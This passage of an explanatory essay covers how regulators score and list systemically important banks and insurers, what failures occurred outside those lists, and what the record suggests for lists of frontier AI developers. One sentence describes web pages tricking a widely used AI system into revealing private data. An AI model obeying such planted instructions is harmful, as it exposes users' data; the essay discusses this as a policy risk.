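| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 383, hard-to-value assets 452, trading and similar securities 459 | 431 |
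| Cross-border activity | Claims 737, liabilities 677 | 707 |

Indicators count equally within a category except in substitutability, where underwriting and trading volume each have half the weight of the other two indicators. HSBC's scores in the five categories average 388, which puts it in the third of five buckets. From January 2027, it must therefore hold extra capital (shareholders' money) equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighting counts a safe government bond for less than a risky loan.

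Cross-border business accounts for much of this. If HSBC scored zero in that category and its other scores stayed the same, its total would be 247 and its extra capital requirement would fall to 1.5%.

The score also depends on what other banks do. The sample's total exposures grew by almost 8% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, so a bank that did not grow would have lost about 7% of its size score. HSBC's disclosure describes the opposite case, in which a bank shrinks but its score rises because the others shrink more.

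### The banks that regulators measure but don't name

The Committee collects data from many more banks than it names. The sample contains the world's 75 largest banks, the banks on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. The sample for the 2025 list included nineteen Chinese banks, five of which made the list, and twelve American banks, eight of which made it.

Commerzbank, a large German bank, is an example of a bank that regulators measure but leave off the list. It was on the first list in 2011 and dropped off a year later. Its figures in EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's data on large EU banks, give a score of about 74, well short of the 130 cut-off. It still has to report all thirteen indicators every year, so if its business grew, supervisors would see its score rising long before it reached the cut-off.

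Banks outside the sample also have to publish the indicators if their exposures exceed €200 billion, though the Committee doesn't score them. A proposed change would raise the threshold to €350 billion. In *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, Walker (2026) calculated in October that this would exempt 24 of these banks, or 60%. Smaller banks would save some work, but the public would know less about the banks most likely to join the list.

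### Judgement, caps and window dressing

Supervisors can override the calculated result, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so rarely and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, because a government might want to favour its own bank. The reverse applies to foreign supervisors.

The French bank BPCE has been close to the threshold for years. The Board removed it from the list in 2017, one of seven changes that GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported, and restored it a year later. In 2020, regreport.info's *JP Morgan Chase gets top scores from large bank systemic risk monitor* reported US Treasury figures that gave BPCE a surcharge of 1% and a score of 129, one point too low for it to be listed on its score alone. Supervisory judgement is the most likely reason it was still listed,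 though the data may also have changed after the Board's decision.

The Committee also caps the substitutability category at 500 points, which helps JPMorgan, the biggest bank, the most. It added the cap because it found in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of assets. If JPMorgan's uncapped score in the category were 1,500, the cap would lower its overall score by 200 points, or two buckets. *Risk.net* reported in *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score* that the cap had kept JPMorgan out of the top bucket for twelve years in a row. The Committee has said that it wants to find a better measure and remove the cap.

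Banks can also influence their scores through timing. Most indicators are year-end figures, so a bank slightly above a threshold can cut back certain business in late December and resume it in January. Regulators call this window dressing. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. It published its final changes on window dressing on 16 October 2026, along with a consultation on the whole scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026).

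National rules can be stricter. In the United States, a bank that scores 130 or more must calculate its surcharge by two methods and use the higher result (Federal Register, 2024). The second method replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, funding that can disappear quickly in a crisis.

### The list of November 2026

The latest list came out on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the 2024 and 2025 lists, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

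| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

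Two banks' capital surcharges are changing. BNP Paribas's will rise from 1.5% to 2%, and that of the Japanese bank MUFG will fall to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). Under the rules, BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to comply, but MUFG's requirement falls immediately unless the Japanese authorities delay it.

The list had 29 banks in both 2011 and 2026, but some of its members changed. Four large Chinese banks joined between 2011 and 2015, and a fifth, Bank of Communications, joined in 2023, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Credit Suisse left in 2023 after UBS took it over in a rescue.

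### The American power to name other firms

Some of the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis, such as the insurer AIG, were not banks. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a nonbank financial company if its distress or the nature of its business could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The company can ask for a hearing and challenge the decision in court, and the Council must reconsider each designation every year.

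Under the Council's 2012 guidance, a company normally moved to closer study if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. The Council then examined the public record and regulators' data, and finally asked the company itself for information. Its members voted on whether to designate each company.

U.S. regulators designated four nonbank companies as systemically important. AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, were the first, in July 2013. The insurer Prudential Financial followed in September 2013, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014.

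Roy Woodall, the Council's independent member with insurance expertise, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife. The Council worried that a troubled insurer might have to sell assets quickly to pay customers who cancelled their policies. Woodall thought it implausible that enough customers would cancel at once to force such sales. Life insurance policies often carry penalties for early cancellation, and a customer whose health has worsened may not be able to buy another. The Council could reply that regulators had underestimated the risks at AIG before 2008, although AIG's problems came mostly from derivatives and securities lending, not from policy cancellations.

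### MetLife in court

MetLife sued in January 2015. On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington found three main faults in the company's designation and threw it out.

The judge found three faults in the Council's designation of MetLife. First, the Council's own guidance had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife was already in distress and asked only what would happen next. Second, it had not properly estimated how much MetLife's creditors and trading partners would lose, or shown how those losses would seriously damage the economy. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge reasoned that a requirement that weakened the company might make distress more likely.

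The first fault was partly one of drafting. The Basel method also ignores how likely a bank is to fail, but it does so openly, whereas the Council lost because it had written one test and applied another. The fault over costs was broader and harder to fix, because regulators can easily estimate the expense of extra capital but not the value of preventing a crisis. Jack Lew, the Treasury secretary, complained that the court had imposed requirements that Congress never enacted. The government appealed, then dropped the case under President Trump in January 2018.

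The other three companies left by different routes. GE Capital sold most of its businesses, cutting its assets by more than half, and the Council released it in June 2016. A regulator would hope for this result, since the company became less dangerous to escape the rules. The Council released AIG in September 2017. AIG had also shrunk since the crisis, but the vote was split, and several members appointed by Trump had joined by then. The Council released Prudential last, in October 2018. Prudential had grown since its designation, so its release had more to do with a change in the regulators' analysis than in the company.

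Since then there appear to have been no designated nonbank companies of this kind. The Council still supervises by name in one area, clearing houses and payment systems. It designated eight of them in 2012 under a separate part of the Act, and they have stayed on its list.

### Activities first, and back again

In December 2019 the Council rewrote its guidance to make designation a last resort. It would first look for risky activities across the financial system and ask the regulators responsible for them to act. It would consider naming a company only if that didn't work, and only after weighing costs against benefits and estimating how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. The last two conditions followed the reasoning of the MetLife decision.

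A decent argument for this order is that naming only the largest of ten firms that run the same risk gives customers a reason to move to the other nine, whereas a rule on the activity would cover all ten. The Council had already taken this approach to asset managers in 2014, when it told its staff to study the industry's products and activities instead of individual companies.

The main objection is that the Council can't write most of these rules. It can recommend a rule to another regulator, which can decline and explain why, and some activities may have no federal regulator with the power to act. Janet Yellen, President Biden's Treasury secretary, said that designating a company under the 2019 process could take six years, which might be too late.

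In November 2023 the Council reversed the policy. It could again consider naming a company without first trying to address the risks from its activities, and it no longer had to weigh costs against benefits or assess how likely the company was to fall into financial distress. In a separate document, it described how it would look for risks from both firms and activities. The Council did not name any firms under the new policy before the Biden administration ended.

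In 2026 the Council can still designate a company under Dodd-Frank if it has the votes, but that seems unlikely to happen soon. In December 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and the Council's chair, said that it would put more weight on economic growth and on removing burdensome rules. In the 16 years since the law passed, the Council has designated four companies, none of which is still designated, and issued three versions of its guidance. Its changes of approach followed changes of president fairly closely.

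### The insurers' list

In July 2013 the Financial Stability Board also named nine systemically important insurers: AIG, Allianz, Aviva, AXA, Generali, MetLife, Ping An, Prudential Financial and the unrelated British company Prudential plc. Ping An was the only one from an emerging economy. In 2015 the Dutch insurer Aegon replaced Generali.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors had designed the method, using data from about 50 insurers. Like the method for banks, it had five categories, but the weights were very different. Size counted for only 5%, connections with other financial firms for 40%, and business outside traditional insurance, such as derivatives trading, for 45%. The supervisors believed that ordinary insurance rarely threatened the financial system. An insurer collects premiums in advance and pays claims over many years, and a homeowner can claim only after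 a loss. A bank, by contrast, may have to repay its depositors at short notice.

MetLife stayed on this list after its court victory because the judge had ruled only on the American Council's decision. The Board named MetLife again eight months later, in November 2016, on what turned out to be its last list. The Board published no new list in 2017 or 2018, suspended the exercise from the beginning of 2020, and ended it in December 2022. Its plan to make the nine insurers hold extra capital never took effect.

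The supervisors gave two main reasons for the change. One was that insurers can cause trouble together even if none of them is important alone. If fifty medium-sized insurers hold the same kind of bond and all have to sell it in the same week, the price could collapse although no firm on the list has a problem. The other was that a list treats companies on either side of the line too differently, so that the ninth insurer gets special measures while the tenth gets none. They replaced the list with the Holistic Framework, which applies stronger supervision to many more insurers in proportion to their risks. It also includes a yearly worldwide monitoring exercise that collects data on individual companies and the whole sector.

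Critics of the nine-company list could see this as an admission that the list had been the wrong approach, but politics probably mattered too. The United States was lifting its own designations of insurers in 2017 and 2018, which made it awkward to keep three American companies on an international list.

The Financial Stability Board has since resumed naming insurers, but only to identify those that must have plans for their own orderly closure. In November 2025 it updated this list, consulted on how authorities should decide which insurers belong on it, and reaffirmed the Holistic Framework, according to its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025).

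## What happened outside the financial lists

The Financial Stability Board has published its list of global banks for 15 years, long enough to check what went wrong around it. The failures of those years were of different kinds, though critics of the list tend to group them together. Some of the trouble came from firms that a list of banks was never going to cover. One listed bank collapsed. Some business may also have left the listed banks because they have to hold extra capital. Movement from firms under a rule to firms outside it is called migration, and it is the only one of these problems that is a side effect of having a list.

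### Loans that moved to other banks

The best evidence that activity moved outside the lists comes from American corporate lending. *GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) found that listed banks lent less to companies as their capital surcharges rose, and that the companies borrowed from other banks instead.

A draft of the same paper, Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2019), explains the method and gives the sizes of the effects. The researchers used confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans above $1 million at 32 large banks, eight of them on the list, from 2014 to 2017. The surcharge took effect in four equal steps between 2016 and 2019, so it rose each year for reasons unrelated to how any bank was doing. The researchers mainly compared banks that lent to the same company in the same year. If the company's prospects worsen, all its banks have the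 same reason to cut back, so a difference in lending between listed and unlisted banks probably comes from the surcharge.

For each percentage point of surcharge, a listed bank's commitments to a company fell by about 4% relative to those of the company's other banks, or about $3.4 million on the average commitment of $86 million. The estimate was between 2% and 3% when the researchers followed the same bank and borrower over time. In a typical year, a bank ended or didn't renew a loan to about 30% of its borrowers, and each point of surcharge raised that share by about three percentage points.

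Neither companies' total bank borrowing nor their investment fell. The share of a company's credit from unlisted banks rose by about one percentage point for each point of average surcharge on its lenders. The average company's exposure was 0.44 points, which implies a small shift of less than half a percentage point. The surcharges were still being phased in, so the eventual shift may have been larger.

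The loans also moved to similar banks. The 24 unlisted banks in the study were large too, and they faced comparable capital and liquidity rules and the same stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The study can't show how much lending moved to private funds, because the loan records covered only banks. Favara and colleagues also warn that a company that lost one lender could easily find another during the growth years of 2014 to 2017, but might not do so as easily in a recession.

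An international study, *GSIB status and corporate lending*, uses a leak in which the Financial Times published a partly accurate version of the list. It finds that being named reduced a bank's syndicated loans (loans that several banks make together) to risky companies by 8%. Those companies then grew and invested less than similar companies that borrowed from unlisted banks, so they can't have replaced all the lost credit. The study attributes the fall in lending to stricter supervision rather than the surcharge.

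The two results may both be right, since they cover different countries and kinds of loan. If risky borrowers got less credit overall, part of the risk disappeared instead of moving, which is arguably what regulators wanted, though it hurt the borrowers.

### Shrinking in December

Listed banks can also respond with window dressing, by shrinking briefly at the end of the year. Until 2021, year-end figures made up nearly 87% of a bank's score.

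Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used quarterly data from the end of 2014 to early 2020 to estimate what the scores of 166 EU banks would have been at other times of year. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 points for the average bank and by nearly 20 points for listed banks. Some listed banks' scores fell by more than 70 points.

A fall of 20 points matters only to a bank near the edge of its bucket. A bank that scores 240 in September and 225 on 31 December drops from the second bucket to the first, and its extra capital requirement falls from 1.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €500 billion, the bank needs €2.5 billion less capital.

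Up to 13 banks gained in this way in at least one year. Ten of them would otherwise have been in a higher bucket, and three would have joined the list. Garcia and colleagues estimate the total saving at more than €31 billion of capital a year. They think these numbers are probably too low, because their comparison figures are from the end of September, when a bank may already have shrunk a little.

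Some details point to the surcharge as a reason banks shrink in December, though they have others, such as taxes, contributions to deposit insurance, and customers who close positions before the holidays. EU countries keep national lists of important banks, which depend largely on a bank's share of its home market, so a bank cannot easily get off them by shrinking for a few weeks. Banks on the national lists shrank no more than other banks that report the data. Neither did global banks whose national surcharge was at least as high as the global one, and who therefore had nothing to gain from a lower global score.

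Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested the cause more directly, using quarterly data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a bucket boundary, which could lower their capital requirements by shrinking slightly, with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the surcharge began in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others.

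Naylor and colleagues estimate that the list accounts for about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or some €30 trillion. That is about 5% of the world total, although it is a face value used to calculate payments, and the sums at risk are far smaller. Derivatives make up only about a fifteenth of a bank's score, so the response is surprisingly large. They are more cautious about their results for repos, which are short-term loans against securities, because those results were weaker.

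A paper from Germany's central bank by Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam also reports that listed banks cut the relevant exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary (2025), *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, is sceptical and asks in its post *GSIB scores and window dressing* where the "smoking gun" is. The trade group has an obvious interest, since its members would have to collect daily figures under the proposed remedy, but its doubt about cause was fair before 2024, when most studies could show only that listed banks shrank more than others.

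Banks that shrink at year-end take the business back in January, so this is not really migration. But it let some banks operate all year with less capital than the rules intended, and kept up to three off the list altogether. In October 2026 the Basel Committee adopted changes meant to stop year-end shrinking.

### The nonbank half of finance

People who think that the rules pushed risk out of the banks often cite the size of the nonbank sector, which includes insurers, pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) measures it every year in 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90% of the world's output. Nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of all financial assets, according to FSB (2025). Their assets grew 9.4% that year, while banks' assets grew 4.7%. The FSB had published no newer figure by late November 2026.

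The 51% is weak evidence about the effect of lists. Pension funds and insurers hold much of the money, and most of it would not have been in a bank anyway. The FSB attributes the growth in 2024 partly to rising asset prices and investors' appetite for risk, and rising prices can change the share even if no one moves any money. Suppose banks hold $100 of loans and funds hold $100 of shares. If share prices rise by 10% and the loans stay the same, the nonbank share goes from 50% to just over 52%.

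The timing doesn't fit very well either. The nonbank share rose from a little over 40% in 2008 to about half in 2019. The surcharges became fully effective only at the start of 2019, and the FSB describes the 2024 share as similar to its level before the pandemic. Stricter rules for banks in general may well have contributed to the earlier rise, along with low interest rates and growing pension savings. The surcharges of 1% to 2.5% for about 30 banks can explain only a small part of the rise.

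### Money market funds, March 2020

A money market fund takes cash from companies and households and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and businesses. Investors can withdraw every day, as they can from a bank, but the fund has no capital and no deposit insurance. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell short-term debt that few people want to buy in a panic. Investors who leave early get the full price and those who remain share the losses, so everyone has a reason to leave early.

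That happened in September 2008 and again in March 2020. Between 11 and 24 March 2020, investors took about $100 billion, or 30% of the assets, out of the American funds that lent to businesses and served large institutions. The Federal Reserve announced on 18 March that it would lend to banks so they could buy the funds' assets, and the withdrawals soon eased.

The bank list did not cause this run. The same kind of run happened three years before the list existed, and the US Treasury had to guarantee the funds. Adding the largest funds to a list would probably have helped little, because investors were fleeing a type of fund rather than particular firms.

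Regulators had tried a rule on the activity instead, and it seems to have made things worse. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted a rule that let a fund charge for withdrawals or suspend them once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In 2020 investors watched that percentage and withdrew their money before it fell to 30%. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and the withdrawal restrictions in 2023.

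### Archegos, March 2021

Archegos Capital Management was Bill Hwang's family office, a firm that invests one family's money. Family offices don't have to register with the SEC as investment advisers. Between March 2020 and March 2021, Archegos turned about $1.5 billion into more than $35 billion and controlled about $160 billion of positions in a few companies' shares.

Archegos got most of that exposure through swaps. In a swap, the client puts down a deposit called margin, the bank buys the shares, and the client receives any gains and pays for any losses. Suppose the shares are worth $100 and the margin is $10. If the price falls by 30% and the client can't pay, the bank sells the shares for $70, keeps the $10 and loses $20. Archegos had such deals with many banks at once, and none of them knew how much it had borrowed elsewhere. In late March 2021, shares in the media company ViacomCBS,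 one of its largest holdings, fell sharply, and Archegos could not pay.

| Bank | On the global list | Approximate loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Suisse | yes | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | no | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | yes | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | yes | $0.9 billion |
| MUFG | yes | $0.3 billion |

Archegos was outside the list, but nearly all of its risk passed through banks that supervisors already watched closely. Supervisors could have asked each bank how much margin it took and added up the positions across banks, so the gap was partly one of supervision. Archegos was hardly a case of migration, because Hwang had turned the firm into a family office after his earlier hedge fund pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012. A jury convicted him over Archegos in 2024, partly for misleading the banks.

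None of the banks failed that year, which counts in favour of the capital rules. Credit Suisse had to raise new capital within weeks.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States. Its size would have earned it roughly 20 points, far below the 130 needed for the global list.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and about 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. On 12 March the authorities used the systemic-risk exception in a 1991 law to protect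 every depositor, as they had at Continental Illinois in 1984. They did the same for Signature Bank in New York, which had about $110 billion in assets.

Over a weekend, a bank that regulators had not treated as systemic turned out to be systemic. Many other banks had losses on the same kind of bonds, and officials feared that those banks' uninsured depositors would leave too. A similar worry had led insurance supervisors to give up their own list.

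However, American law was meant to cover banks like SVB whether or not they were on the global list. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required any American bank with $50 billion or more in assets to meet stricter standards, including yearly stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised that automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve chose light requirements in 2019. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015.

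SVB's assets then grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years. They passed $100 billion in the last quarter of 2020, but the rules used a four-quarter average, which passed that mark only in 2021. The rules also allowed long transition periods, so SVB's first stress test under them was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 estimated that the old rules would have required SVB to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and that SVB would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022.

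The old threshold might not have saved SVB. The stress tests of the time mostly modeled a recession with falling interest rates, while SVB's problem was rising ones. Supervisors had already identified many of its weaknesses and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed. But under the old rules, a liquidity shortfall would have given them a reason to act sooner.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She argues that a fixed threshold gradually catches banks that have not grown relative to the economy. That is a fair complaint, but it would not have justified Congress's 2018 increase from $50 billion to $250 billion. Prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, which would have raised the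 threshold to about $58 billion. SVB passed that figure years before it failed.

A threshold covers newcomers automatically only as long as legislators don't raise it. Firms below it or slightly above it have good reason to lobby for a higher one, and legislators raised it in 2018.

After SVB failed, some money moved from smaller banks to the largest ones, the opposite of what critics of the list expected. The Federal Reserve's early figures showed deposits at smaller banks falling by about $120 billion in a week, while the 25 largest gained about $67 billion. Depositors probably thought the government would never let the biggest banks fail, much as investors did in 1984. When First Republic, another unlisted bank of about SVB's size, failed on 1 May, regulators sold it to JPMorgan, the bank with the highest score on the list.

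### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse had been on the list since 2011. Its requirement had fallen in one of the changes that GlobalCapital reported, and by 2022 the bank was in the lowest bucket, with a surcharge of 1%. At the end of that year its core capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above what its regulator required.

Credit Suisse failed because customers stopped trusting it. The Archegos loss was one in a series of scandals, and the bank lost 7.3 billion Swiss francs in 2022. Clients withdrew more than 110 billion francs in the last three months of that year. SVB's collapse made investors nervous about banks everywhere, and on 15 March 2023 Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. The Swiss central bank offered 50 billion francs the same night, but that was not enough.

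By 19 March the authorities had arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in emergency loans. The regulator also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, a step that a Swiss court found unlawful in October 2025.

Credit Suisse was already on the list, so its case is no argument for a longer one. It had the closure plan that listed banks need, which is meant to make this kind of rescue unnecessary. Swiss officials still preferred a takeover, partly because they feared that closing a global bank during a panic would spread the panic. The takeover left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two.

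Still, Credit Suisse's capital did some good. Depositors lost nothing, and the bank had tens of billions of francs in capital left when UBS took it over.

### Did the list do its job?

The list was meant to make the largest banks safer, and its defenders can point out that they are. The core capital of the largest American banks rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12.5% in 2017. Only one listed bank failed during the pandemic, the Archegos collapse and the bank failures of 2023. (Dexia, a Belgian and French bank on the first list, was already being rescued when the list came out.) The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) found that large international banks' capital ratios were stable in mid-2025. In May 2026, the committee's members considered the banking system resilient despite the conflict in the Middle East, with robust capital and liquidity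 (Basel Committee, 2026).

On this view, money funds and family offices are other regulators' responsibility, so a list of banks should not be blamed for problems there.

The defence is partly right, but it gives the list too much credit. Most of the new capital came from rules that apply to all large banks. The surcharge adds 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and some European banks avoided part of it each December.

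Capital ratios can also improve without any new capital. Big banks calculate their risk-weighted assets using their own estimates of how risky each borrower is. A bank with $10 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%, which rises to 12.5% if it revises its estimates and the assets fall to $80. Favara and colleagues found that for each point of surcharge, the share of borrowers that listed banks rated as high-risk fell by about two percentage points. Part of this was probably a real reduction in risk, because the banks also asked for more collateral and guarantees, but the researchers could not tell how much.

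Governments named these banks to protect everyone else from their failure, so the harder question is whether the danger has decreased overall or partly moved to lenders that regulators know less about. The evidence on corporate loans suggests that a small amount of lending moved, mostly to other supervised banks. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, are less well understood. In May the Basel Committee judged banks' direct exposure to them to be contained, but it was watching the indirect links. The FSB reports that regulators are severely limited in what they can find out about private credit, so nobody has a reliable figure for those links.

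## How far the financial record applies to AI commitments

Governments watch big banks mainly because a bank might fail, and the Financial Stability Board's list is meant to make failure less likely and less damaging. But an AI developer can cause harm while its business is thriving. Regulators also score banks on the assumption that a bigger, better-connected bank would do more damage if it failed, whereas a small AI laboratory could publish a single model that helps thousands of hackers.

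Some AI risk resembles banking risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. A successful attack on it, for example through web pages that trick it into revealing private data, could make systems fail across the economy at once. A list of the largest firms suits that risk fairly well. It suits the risks of weapons and hacking much less, because a model with few customers can be just as dangerous.

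### Choosing and refusing

| | Global bank list | AI lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses | Regulators, starting from a score | A government invites, and the company agrees |
| Can a firm refuse? | No, though it can shrink | Yes, by not signing |
| When the list changes | Reviewed every November | No schedule; the Seoul list has grown once |
| What naming brings | Extra capital, a closure plan and closer supervision | Standing with governments, and sometimes a hand in the text |
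| Known causes of gaps | Some lending moved, and some banks shrink each December | Geography, founding dates and refusal |

Scores alone don't determine the bank list. Under the Basel Committee's rules, supervisors can propose adjustments after they see the scores, the Committee makes recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board and national authorities decide. But outsiders can check most of the result, because the Committee publishes the cut-off and the sample totals, and the banks publish their figures. Outsiders can't do a similar check to find out why Zhipu was on the Seoul list in 2024 and Alibaba was not.

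Unlike the list of banks, an AI list depends on the companies' consent, which affects the text of the commitments as well as the membership. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Seoul commitments probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

MetLife had to sue to escape its designation, while Microsoft and Amazon just didn't sign the White House accord. AI companies can't always refuse so easily. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 after its release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. MetLife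 won in court by holding the Council to its own published guidance, but a developer has a harder time challenging criteria that it can't read.

The AI lists differ most from the modern bank list in how being named affects a company. They are more like the 1984 list, which helped the banks on it without giving them any duties. AI signatories have taken on some duties, but mostly undemanding ones, and they get access to presidents and ministers. Banks now shrink in December to lower their scores, and there is no sign that an AI company has tried as hard to get off a list.

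### No known case of migration in AI

Researchers have measured how bank lending moved after the capital surcharge, but no comparable study of AI developers seems to exist. Most omissions from the AI lists have simpler explanations. DeepSeek is Chinese, Safe Superintelligence was founded a month after the Seoul summit, and Meta chose not to sign the EU's code.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a developer could avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Thomas wants a regulator to be able to designate newcomers that are "plainly structured to evade the rules". Neither work cites a developer that has done this or that stayed off a list to escape the burden of being on it.

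Meta's refusal to sign the EU code comes closest to the financial cases, since the company said publicly that the code went too far. But the AI Act applies to Meta anyway, and no business moved to another firm as a result. Researchers have left signatories to found companies that signed nothing, which looks a little like migration, but there is no evidence that any of them left because of the commitments.

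This is weak reassurance, because the commitments have required so little that companies had hardly any reason to avoid them. If signing an AI list meant, say, delaying every release by three months, an unlisted competitor would have a real advantage, and customers might move to it.

The restrictions on Anthropic may offer a way to test this. According to CSIS, a directive of 12 June barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Chinese open-weight models stayed available to them. Usage records from before, during and after the restrictions might show whether customers moved to Chinese models and whether they came back. The restrictions were sudden and short, so these records would probably understate the effect of a permanent rule.

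### Three views on whom to cover

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code. The frameworks share the same main duties: developers should assess and reduce the risks of their models, and write and publish a safety framework. They differ on which developers have these duties, and the financial record is most useful on that question.

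The best argument for covering a few firms by name is that few firms carry most of the risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why that was a reasonable assumption for several years. Better models came mainly from bigger training runs, which need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Regulators could see who was buying them and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Tim Fist defended the first White House list on similar grounds in 2023.

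The argument weakens as progress comes from other sources, such as the long reasoning that made OpenAI's small o1-mini so good at coding. Some of the listed companies also no longer defend naming specific companies as a long-term solution. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want a federal law, because its proposal would override state laws on the same risks.

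Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover firms by a measurable trait, using a $1 billion spending test. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time.

The comparison with banks has some support in research on bank regulation. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, point out that rules on firms constrain combinations of activities, and that much of finance consists of such combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an AI example in which a developer has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. A rule that checks each model separately might pass both, although someone inside the company could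 use them together to design a pathogen. A rule on the company can also cover stolen research secrets and dishonest employees, which aren't properties of any model.

Spending thresholds can cover too many companies or too few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a company's size can catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely avoid this by counting only spending on general-purpose AI. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this problem.

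Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that this would cover only a small number of companies. Most of them are probably on the existing lists already. Unlike a list of names, though, the thresholds would also cover any new company that later passed them, without anyone having to invite it.

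**Rules could cover models or activities, whoever is behind them.** A model that can hack into a power station is equally dangerous whether Google or a start-up trained it. CSET argues for compute thresholds, which the EU uses, on the grounds that compute tracks ability well. OpenAI proposes that the government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release, with the power to recommend changes but not to block a model.

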